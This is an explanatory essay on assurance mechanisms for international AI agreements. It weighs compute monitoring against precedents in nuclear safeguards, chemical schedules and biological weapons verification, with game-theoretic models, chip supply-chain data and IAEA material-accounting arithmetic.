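# Verifying AI agreements by monitoring an essential ingredient: how assurance mechanisms work between rivals

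## What an assurance mechanism is and why rivals need one

An assurance mechanism is a process that lets each party to an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. States have relied on such mechanisms for decades to limit nuclear weapons, and since about 2023 researchers have been working out similar ones for advanced AI. Most of these mechanisms track an ingredient the dangerous technology needs, such as uranium for a bomb or specialised computer chips for a powerful AI model.

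Rivals need assurance mechanisms because both may prefer mutual restraint, yet neither will hold back without some way of knowing that the other is holding back too. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) call this problem the assurance dilemma in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. US Vice President JD Vance faced it in a May 2025 interview for the New York Times' *Interesting Times with Ross Douthat*, when asked whether the United States would pause the development of the most advanced AI if the risks became intolerable. Vance said he did not know, because if America paused, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?"

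### Two games with different remedies

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models for a situation like this. The table shows the prisoner's dilemma as given in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) and the assurance game as given in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which calls it a trust dilemma. Both games are symmetric, so the table lists only one player's payoff for each outcome.

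| What happens | Payoff to our side in Gan's prisoner's dilemma | Payoff to our side in Katzke and Futerman's assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides hold back | 2.5 | 10 |
| We race, the rival holds back | 3.2 | 2 |
| Both sides race | 1.0 | 1 |
| We hold back, the rival races | 0.6 | 0 |

(Katzke and Futerman's printed table agrees with their text only if one reads the column player's number first.)

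In Gan's game, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 3.2 rather than 2.5 if the rival holds back, and 1.0 rather than 0.6 if the rival races. So both race and get 1.0 each, although both would have preferred the 2.5 they would each get if both held back. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tested a game of this form in 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times.

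In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 to each country. Full strategic control is worth another 4, which the two countries split evenly unless only one of them races. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country races, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, while a country that races alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan chose these values for illustration and they are not based on evidence.

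In the assurance game, a side that knows its rival is holding back has no temptation to race, because it gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. If it expects the rival to race, it does better by racing as well, which gets it 1 instead of 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither side gains by changing its own move alone. Which one occurs depends on what each side believes about the other.

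Reliable information can therefore be almost enough by itself to get both rivals in an assurance game to hold back. Let p be the probability that the rival is holding back. Holding back yields 10p on average and racing yields 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is the better choice once p exceeds about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and still work. The threshold is sensitive to the payoffs, however. If racing alone paid 9 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 50 percent, and if it paid more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

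In a prisoner's dilemma, a country that is certain its rival has paused still has a reason to cheat, because cheating has a higher payoff than pausing (3.2 against 2.5 in Gan's model). Information about the rival becomes useful when a country can respond to cheating. In the model, a country that learns in time of a secret advance restarts its own program, which cuts the cheat's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because the honest country also does better by restarting (1.0) than by waiting (0.6). *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which discusses a proposal for chips that enforce agreed rules, makes a similar argument. It answers the objection that one side would always defect by arguing that the other side can immediately abandon the agreement too once it detects the defection.

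In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of timely discovery lowers the expected value of cheating to 2.5, the same as the value of complying. This only removes the expected gain from cheating, and a country that cheats anyway still succeeds about two times in three. Each country's gain from cooperating, 1.5 in the example, also limits the burden of monitoring it will accept. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium however good the monitoring is, so the two governments still have to choose restraint together.

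People disagree about which game the United States and China are in. Katzke and Futerman start from the main premise of the case for racing, that superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, they argue, rivals have reason to attack before the project is complete, losing control of the system would threaten the owner's survival, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. A state that cares most about survival would then prefer that nobody build it.

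Their own example shows how much the decision to build superintelligence still depends on belief. In it, Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. It considers both outcomes equally ruinous, so it builds. Inspections that lowered the 20 percent estimate below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

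The argument weakens if governments also value winning for its own sake. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. By this measure, any pause reduces a country's security, so each side cuts safety work to the minimum and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, so the conclusion follows largely from the model's setup.

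In some conflicts, neither side wants restraint. In the race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two reckless players earn 2 each per round and two careful ones earn 1, which game theorists call a deadlock. Careful play can be better for both only because danger builds up over the whole race. Two careful players expect 59 each in total, while two reckless ones expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so the careful pair does better once the risk of disaster passes about 13 percent. A government's estimate of the danger can therefore decide whether it has any use for an agreement. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) stresses that verification cannot create that interest, because a leader who expects a lasting monopoly on the best AI has little reason to accept monitoring.

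At the other extreme, the 2002 Moscow Treaty on American and Russian nuclear warheads had no verification provisions. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) cites Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's explanation to the Senate that neither side had an interest in evading the treaty. Few people would say that of an AI agreement today. A cautious designer would plan for a prisoner's dilemma, because a regime strong enough for that would also work in an assurance game, while one designed for an assurance game might not work in a prisoner's dilemma.

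### Monitoring, verification, judgement, enforcement

Arms controllers use the word "verification" inconsistently. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, uses it for the whole process of gathering and analysing information to judge compliance. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* calls the gathering "monitoring" and uses "verification" only for the judgement, which it places at the political level. Separating four steps is clearer.

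The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of ground-launched missiles, illustrates monitoring, verification, compliance judgement and enforcement. It permitted x-rays of missile canisters at a resolution that revealed the type of missile inside but no sensitive design details. Taking the image is monitoring, the collection of data. Comparing it with the treaty's terms and the other side's declarations is verification. Governments then judge compliance by deciding whether a doubtful image amounts to a breach, and their response to a breach is enforcement.

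Whether a treaty can be verified well enough is a political judgement, because the evidence never removes all doubt. Woolf writes that no treaty is "100% verifiable", and the usual American test has been whether the United States could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to offset it. Governments can disagree about how much doubt to accept even when they rely on the same science. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a seismologist. The treaty agreed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that required inspectors.

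Enforcement can fail even when monitoring and verification work. During the 1970s and 1980s, many American analysts opposed arms control treaties with the Soviet Union, however close the monitoring, because they believed the United States would detect violations but lack the military means or political will to respond. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*, likewise find that success in settling compliance disputes has often depended more on politics than on technique. Institutions also separate verification from enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies what states do with nuclear material but refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council.

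An assurance mechanism covers both monitoring and verification, and it has to produce evidence good enough to judge whether the parties are complying. It also lets a party that is keeping its word show this openly and regularly, which is what an assurance game requires. UNIDIR warns that a cheat may use inspections to obtain a "clean bill of health", and that a party that wants to look deeply into its rival's affairs must usually accept equal intrusion into its own.

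### Watching an ingredient

Regimes tend to monitor an ingredient of the forbidden object. Inspectors could in principle search for the object itself, but for AI that object is a trained model, a computer file that is easy to copy and hide and hard to judge from the outside. Treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons rely on tracking uranium and the plants that enrich it. For AI, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse see the closest counterpart in compute, the computing power used to make and run a model. A large training effort needs chips, electricity and coordination on an industrial scale, so it can generate evidence before the model exists. However, a regime that monitors compute controls a warning sign and does not measure the dangerous capability itself.

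An AI chip is a processor that carries out many simple calculations at once. A group of chips under one operator's control is a cluster, and a building that houses one or more clusters is a data center. Developers use the chips for training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. They also use them for inference, which means running the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks. The same chips can do both, which is one reason counting them isn't enough to determine whether their owner is complying with an agreement.

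Analysts measure the size of a computation in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP per second at the precision common in training. Because chips differ in speed, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents, so a chip half as fast as an H100 counts as 0.5. A developer that runs 10,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days at 40 percent of their top speed uses about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

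A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which an agreement's rules apply. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the rules would cover the run in the example but not a university project a thousand times smaller. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly sets its scope at thousands of high-end chips working for several months. A much lower threshold would intrude on small clusters and even consumer hardware, and would require more precise methods, since a small violation can fall within the margin of error.

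### What the parties declare and what they leave out

Verification usually begins with a declaration, in which a party states what it holds, where it holds it, and how it uses it. The verifying party then has to establish that the declared activity obeys the rules and that the declaration omits no significant activity.

Baker and colleagues split each task again to get four ways of breaking an AI agreement. A developer might lie about what a declared computation was. It might describe the computation truthfully but hope nobody notices a missing approval or a prohibited dataset. It might run an undeclared computation on a cluster inspectors know about, or build a cluster they don't know about. A rational cheat picks the route least likely to be discovered, so excellent checks on three routes do little good if the fourth is unchecked. Small violations along several routes can also add up to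 a large one.

Daley works through a demanding case, in which the United States and China must declare in advance every training run above a compute threshold and submit it to monitoring. First, the parties choose the ingredient, here a defined set of AI chips, and count how many each side holds. They then search for undeclared chips and check what the declared ones are doing by comparing operators' tamper-evident records with the chip inventories and other evidence. The parties have to protect secrets during these checks, because the records could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power or how a leading laboratory organises its training. They also have to respond in time. If the alarm comes after the developer has trained and copied the model, it is too late to serve as a warning.

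## Choosing the ingredient to monitor

Six tests help decide whether an ingredient is worth monitoring. It should be necessary for the forbidden result and hard to substitute, so that a cheater cannot switch to something unmonitored. Few suppliers should make it, so that inspectors can track it from the factory. Inspectors should be able to count it and to tell its forbidden use from its permitted use. A dangerous quantity should also leave signs that outsiders can detect.

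No known ingredient passes all six tests, and each failure makes a different part of verification harder. When thousands of firms make the ingredient, inspectors have to search for stocks they never saw leave a factory. If its uses look alike from outside, inspectors have to enter facilities to watch how it is used, and the inspected party has to decide how much to let them see.

### Why some technologies resist arms control

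In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) asked why states have managed to limit some military technologies but not others. Nearly every weapon has a civilian counterpart, so they looked at how the relationship between the two differs from one technology to another and settled on two variables.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert a civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need to see more. High integration makes each inspection riskier for the inspected party, because an inspector who comes to check one thing also learns about many others.

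| | Military use is easy to tell apart | Military use is hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range missiles since 1970) | Agreement needs intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate (nuclear technology) |
| **Many uses** | States check from a distance or restrict the inspectors (warships, aircraft) | A "dead zone" in which agreements fail (cyber weapons, recent drones) |

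To test the theory, they divided the history of 24 weapons technologies into 29 episodes, giving a technology two episodes if its character changed. They scored 23 episodes as strongly supporting the theory, one as moderately supporting it and five as neutral. These results should be treated with some caution because the same researchers coded the technologies and judged the outcomes.

Technologies that changed category provide stronger evidence. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both missile and space launch sites, and the talks failed when the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in hardened underground silos, while space rockets still launched from large open pads. The United States dropped its demand for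 inspections, and the two sides agreed to limit missiles. Relations and spy satellites had also improved, but a 1971 American intelligence estimate stressed the visible differences between missiles and space rockets.

A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. In talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle among the banned systems. Those talks failed, as did two later rounds in the 1980s.

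### Uranium and plutonium

Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a bomb's chain reaction, does well on most of the tests. Every nuclear weapon needs it, and it has no substitute. States make it in specialised plants, inspectors can weigh it, and instruments can match the radiation it gives off to its composition.

Its weakness is that peaceful and military production look alike. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and the CIA warned in a 1957 report that a country with a sizeable civilian programme needed little extra investment to start a weapons programme. The detailed accounting rules described in the next section exist largely for this reason.

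States still accepted inspectors, which Vaynman and Volpe attribute to low integration. Even full access to a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks, aircraft or ordinary factories. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to spy on their nuclear industry, but not on other industries. They also recognised that inspections would show Moscow that Bonn was not secretly building a bomb, which gave Moscow less reason to attack.

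### Chemicals in three lists

Chemical weapons are a closer precedent for AI because ordinary industry also uses their ingredients. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, therefore sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much legitimate industry needs them.

Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with modest commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both inks and mustard gas. For most of these, a plant that handles more than a tonne a year must appear in its government's annual declaration. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient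 of plastics that armies used as a poison gas in the First World War. The declaration threshold for these is 30 tonnes a year.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons routinely visit declared plants above certain sizes. Any member may also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspected state cannot refuse, although it may cover equipment and negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter. No member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the procedure would work against a determined cheat.

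The lists also leave out some chemicals that can easily substitute for the listed ones. Chlorine is not listed because too many industries depend on it. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018. Members added the Novichok nerve agents to the lists only in 2019, the year after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury. The convention bans using any toxic chemical as a weapon, but inspectors routinely monitor only those the rules require them to count.

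### Biological agents, the case without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has 189 parties and no standing verification system. It bans microbes and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so whether a flask of microbes is legal depends on its owner's intent. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

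The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and belonged to a programme employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on tainted meat. The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. A joint American and British team visited supposedly civilian sites in 1991 and concluded that they were part of a secret weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme the following year.

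Also in 1991, the convention's members set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to find out whether verification was technically possible. The group examined 21 measures, from declarations and satellite images to sampling and continuous monitoring. It assessed how well each measure could distinguish forbidden work from permitted work, what it would cost, and what harm it would do to research and industry. In its 1993 report, the group concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could make the convention more effective.

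Negotiators spent the next several years trying to turn this into a protocol. By 2001 they had a draft that would have required states to declare certain facilities, accept visits to them, and submit to investigations when another member suspected a breach. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that the measures would not catch cheats but would expose American biodefence work and company secrets. The negotiations ended without an agreed text.

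The technical objection was real, but Daley points out that the protocol also failed for ordinary political reasons. Drug companies feared for the confidentiality of their production methods. Several developing countries wanted Western governments to loosen restrictions on exports of biological equipment to members, but those governments refused. Biodefence programmes were awkward because defenders study the same weapons as attackers. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that a CIA contractor had tested how Soviet-type bomblets spread biological agents, and experts still dispute whether this was legal. The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged biological attack, but only after the event and with experts called from a list.

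Vaynman and Volpe's variables do not fully explain why chemical weapons have inspectors and biological weapons do not. They rate chemistry, and biology since 1953, as hard to distinguish, little used by armed forces and very widely used in industry. Yet they put chemistry among the technologies that inspections can manage and biology in the dead zone. Countability probably accounts for part of the difference, and politics must account for much of the rest. A chemical arsenal takes tonnes of precursors, which leave a trail of orders and deliveries, whereas a microbe can grow from a tiny sample into a large stock within days, so a month-old inventory is of little use.

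### The case for compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard argument for monitoring compute. It begins with the claim that compute is necessary for AI development. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Computation per dollar doubled only about every two years, so developers were paying for ever larger clusters. They did so because results improved predictably with scale. Compute is harder to replace than most inputs, but better algorithms do replace some of it, a problem that a later section discusses.

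Sastry and colleagues then name four properties that make compute practical to govern:

- **Detectability.** A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and its owner needs a large building, a power connection and permits. Some data centers may still be underground or inside other industrial sites.
- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas published data or code is beyond recall.
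- **Quantifiability.** Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections.
- **Supply chain concentration.** A handful of companies control the key steps in making the chips.

Compute is also rivalrous, meaning that a chip working on one task cannot work on another at the same time. This lets parties account for how their compute was used. A chapter in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) suggests that they account for most of their computing power, until the unexplained remainder, or "dark compute", is small enough to accept. Data use cannot be tallied this way, because many people can use the same data at once.

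Chips differ from uranium in several ways that Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, and in others. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards have no instrument that can pick out a crate of them. A chip is also more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing rather than being the material processed. The most serious difference is that a trained model's weights are much closer to a finished product than a bomb design is. Bomb designs have leaked before, but they are of little use without fissile material, whereas anyone who obtains the weights can run the model on a small fraction of the chips that training required.

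### The other inputs to AI

A regime could try to monitor data or algorithms instead of chips, since both are also necessary, but people can copy them very easily. The American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Sastry and colleagues rate each ingredient low, medium or high on four properties. Data and algorithms both rate low for detectability, and algorithms also rate low for excludability, while compute rates high on all four. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the ranking is hard to dispute.

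Skilled staff are scarcer than data and easier to find, since researchers have employers, publications and travel records. But nobody has a good way to measure talent. Citation counts favour older researchers and certain fields, and a free society can do little to restrict what people think about or whom they work with. Monitoring staff can still supplement the monitoring of another ingredient. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies on tracking chips to limit training. It also includes legal bans on some AI research, with separate measures to verify them, so its drafters evidently did not think counting chips would be enough.

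Electricity is easy to measure, and every AI system needs it. However, it comes from many kinds of generator, and every industry uses it, so a 25-megawatt load could be a data center or a factory. Electricity is therefore more useful as a cross-check on a declaration of chips than as the ingredient to monitor.

Model weights, the output of training, are in one respect an attractive target for monitoring, because few organisations can produce the most capable ones. But once the weights exist, an inspector cannot show that nobody has copied them to another site.

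### Who makes the chips in 2026

Sastry and colleagues' market figures date from early 2024 or before, but each step in making an advanced AI chip still has very few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Taiwan's TSMC uses these machines to make the logic, the part of the chip that calculates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that TSMC does about 90 percent of advanced fabrication. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the logic fast enough to keep it busy, comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging that joins memory and logic.

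These steps differ in how closely they are tied to AI. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four leading American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge logic in 2024 and 2025, because phones and computers need it too. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging go almost entirely to AI, and the same four companies took more than 90 percent of both in 2025. An inspector who wants to count AI chips without also checking chips for phones and computers would therefore do better to start with the memory and packaging plants.

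Packaging is becoming somewhat less concentrated as demand outruns supply. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market research firm IDC, reports that TSMC has raised its target to 125,000 wafers a month, compared with an estimated 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. TrendForce, another market research firm, finds that some orders are spilling over to the packaging companies SPIL and Amkor and that Intel's alternative technology is gaining ground. Samsung and Intel remain behind TSMC in making logic chips at the 3-nanometre generation, to which AI chips are now moving. Inspectors would have a few more plants to cover, but the number would still be manageable.

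China is the largest exception to this picture. It cannot buy EUV machines, so its leading chipmaker, SMIC, has used older equipment to make processors for Huawei. This equipment has to expose each layer several times, which raises costs and produces more defects. Memory is another constraint. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before American export controls closed that market. The Chinese company CXMT has been developing its own version. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate that attributes 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China, or less than 6 percent, though several million others have small or unknown owners.

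Export controls can make verification harder. They work because the United States and its allies control the key steps in the supply chain, but they also give China a reason to build its own, which foreign suppliers' records would not cover. An agreement would then have to require Chinese plants to declare their output and admit inspectors. Secret plants are probably not a concern for now. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a factory able to make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly, and expect this to remain true for some years.

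### The objection from civilian use

Chips meet the counting and concentration tests better than almost anything else, and critics focus instead on the test of distinguishing forbidden use from permitted use. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that one model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon with "no inspectable change in inventory". (They disclose that an AI model wrote most of the section containing this argument.) They also point out that chips already get past export controls. In February 2025, for instance, Singapore charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips.

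Vaynman and Volpe use their theory to reach a similar conclusion. In their chapter of the Perry World House collection, they place AI in the dead zone and call proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed. Nuclear inspectors learned little about conventional forces, but checking an AI model would probably require access to its algorithms and training data, which could expose both weapons systems and commercial products.

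Their historical evidence applies less directly to chips than this suggests. For nuclear technology, they scored the capacity to make fissile material, which is the ingredient, but for AI they assess the technology as a whole. They also left components such as microprocessors out of their 29 episodes because these are not weapons in themselves. They expect most of what they left out would score as indistinguishable and highly integrated. That is a reasonable guess about microprocessors in general, which are in every car and washing machine, but an agreement would not need to count those. The AI chips it would count are a narrow product that sits mostly in data centers and depends on memory and packaging with few other uses.

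Narrowing the list solves the counting problem, but inspectors still have to check how the chips are used, because most of these specialised chips do civilian work. What they have to check depends on the wording of the agreement. A ban on military AI would require them to separate military software from civilian software, and the critics are probably right that this is hopeless. A limit on the size of training runs would apply to everyone, whatever the purpose. Inspectors would have to tell a very large training run from many smaller jobs by how the chips are working together. This is still hard, and observation from outside will probably not be enough.

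Secrecy is the hardest part of the objection to answer. The same cluster may serve both customers and an intelligence agency, and an inspector who measures its activity could learn about both. Governments could reduce the overlap by keeping military AI on separate hardware, much as silos once separated missiles from space rockets, and Vaynman and Volpe recommend steps of this kind. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse add that AI chips are general-purpose computers, so engineers can build verification into the hardware itself. Engineers cannot do this with uranium. Later sections consider whether such mechanisms can withstand a hostile state.

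Dodge and Hochberg's remedy also weakens their claim that computing power is not open to inspection. They want strict export controls that extend to cloud services and chips already sold, and nobody could enforce those controls without knowing where the chips are and who is using them.

In the table below, "high" always means that the ingredient suits monitoring. For the five AI inputs and outputs other than electricity, the ratings for few suppliers, countability and detectability come from Sastry and colleagues. The other ratings are judgements based on the evidence above.

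| Ingredient | Necessary | Hard to substitute | Few suppliers | Countable | Detectable from outside | Forbidden use can be told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | High | High | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Scheduled chemicals | Medium | Low | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Biological agents | High | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| AI chips (compute) | High | Medium | High | High | High for large clusters | Low without access |
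| Data | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Algorithms | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Skilled staff | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Electricity | High | High | Low | High | Medium | Low |
| Model weights | High | Medium | High | Low | Low | Low |

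## How nuclear safeguards account for uranium and plutonium

Because peaceful and military enrichment look alike, nuclear inspectors keep accounts of the material itself. The IAEA, which carried out its first inspection in 1962, calls this system safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member without nuclear weapons must place all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities under safeguards. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, which the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, accept safeguards only at certain facilities.

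*Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) compares the core of the safeguards system to an audit. The state declares how much nuclear material it has, plant operators measure it, and inspectors check the figures and look for anything missing. This only works if someone decides how much missing material matters and how quickly inspectors must notice the loss.

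### How much and how soon

The standard safeguards agreement calls for timely detection if "significant quantities" of material are diverted, but it gives no numbers. A group of technical experts that advises the IAEA supplied the numbers later, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. This amount allows for losses during manufacture, so it differs from the critical mass, which is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. For uranium, the IAEA counts only the isotope uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Uranium containing 20 percent or more uranium-235 is highly enriched.

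The timeliness goals in the table come from the 2001 edition of the glossary. Under that edition, the IAEA applied them to any state it had not yet cleared of having undeclared material.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide | 1 month |
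| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built the necessary workshops, rehearsed the process and tested the bomb's other components. Even so, a state that holds plutonium metal could finish the parts before a monthly check. The 2022 edition no longer lists fixed goals, and the IAEA now tailors its inspection plans to each state. (A later section works out breakout times for AI.)

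### Declaring, measuring and balancing

When a state decides to build a plant, it must begin describing the plant to the IAEA, including its layout and how material will flow through it. Inspectors then compare the finished plant with the description and may repeat the check until the plant is decommissioned.

Next, the IAEA divides each site into material balance areas, zones in which the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and take stock of what is inside. A state may ask for a special area around a process step that contains commercial secrets, so that inspectors can account for the material from measurements at the boundary. States guard such secrets closely. In 2004 inspectors arrived at Brazil's Resende enrichment plant and found large parts of it behind walls and coverings, and Brazil and the IAEA took months to agree on a visit.

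The operator records every receipt and shipment in a ledger and regularly takes a physical inventory, usually once a year. The state passes the results to the IAEA, which calculates the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening inventory + additions − removals) − closing inventory

The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg, its book inventory is 600 kg. If the operator then finds 590 kg, the MUF is 10 kg.

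A nonzero figure for material unaccounted for (MUF) is more worrying for some forms of material than for others. Fuel assemblies are separate objects that inspectors can count, so their MUF should be zero, and any other result needs an explanation. Powders, liquids and gases almost never balance exactly, because every measurement contains some error and some material sticks to pipes and equipment. MUF can also be negative, which means the operator found more material than the books show.

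Inspectors check the operator's ledger against shipping papers and the state's reports, then remeasure some of the material themselves. They can weigh a container, count the neutrons it emits, or send a sample to the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna. They can also use a special viewer to tell used fuel in a storage pond from a dummy by the blue glow the fuel gives off.

A formula gives the number of containers to check:

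n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of containers, β is the chance of missing a diversion that the IAEA will accept, and D is the number of containers a thief would have to empty to get one significant quantity. If a store holds 100 canisters with 2 kg of plutonium each, a thief would have to empty four. Inspectors must check 44 canisters to have a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of the empty ones, 16 for a 50 percent chance, and 6 for a 20 percent chance.

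A more careful thief would take a little from every canister. Any canister the inspectors picked would then have something missing, but they might not notice without a very precise measurement. They therefore divide the sample between quick methods and precise ones. The IAEA also lists other tricks, such as replacing fuel with dummies and borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. The hardest trick to detect is for the operator to remove material, record honestly that it is missing, and rely on measurement error to explain the gap.

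### How large plants outrun their instruments

The IAEA describes the error of a balance by its standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely repeated results would scatter. It expects a σ of about 0.2 percent of the material at a uranium enrichment plant and 1 percent at a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. The expected σ is 4 percent for stores of scrap and 25 percent for stores of waste.

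If measurement errors follow a normal distribution and no material is missing, the measured MUF will exceed 1.645σ in 5 percent of balances. Inspectors who set their alarm at that level therefore accept a 5 percent false-alarm rate. When material is missing, the measured values scatter around the true loss instead of zero. For inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss, it must be another 1.645σ above the alarm level, or 3.29σ in total.

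Japan designed its large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to produce eight tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Japan could be building irresistible terrorist target, experts say* (2014). With a 1 percent error, σ for a yearly balance is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The alarm level is 132 kg, and a loss has to reach 263 kg, about 33 significant quantities, to have the required 95 percent chance of being detected. If somebody took 8 kg, the probability of an alarm would be about 6 percent, compared with 5 percent if nobody took anything.

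The result doesn't depend much on the exact inputs. SRS Watch (2023), an American campaign group, cites a Japanese utilities' estimate of 6.6 tonnes a year, which still gives a σ of more than eight significant quantities. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 1990 that a loss at Rokkasho would have to reach 246 kg to be detected. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1 percent, the example in the 2022 glossary, raises the loss needed for detection in the eight-tonne case to about 318 kg.

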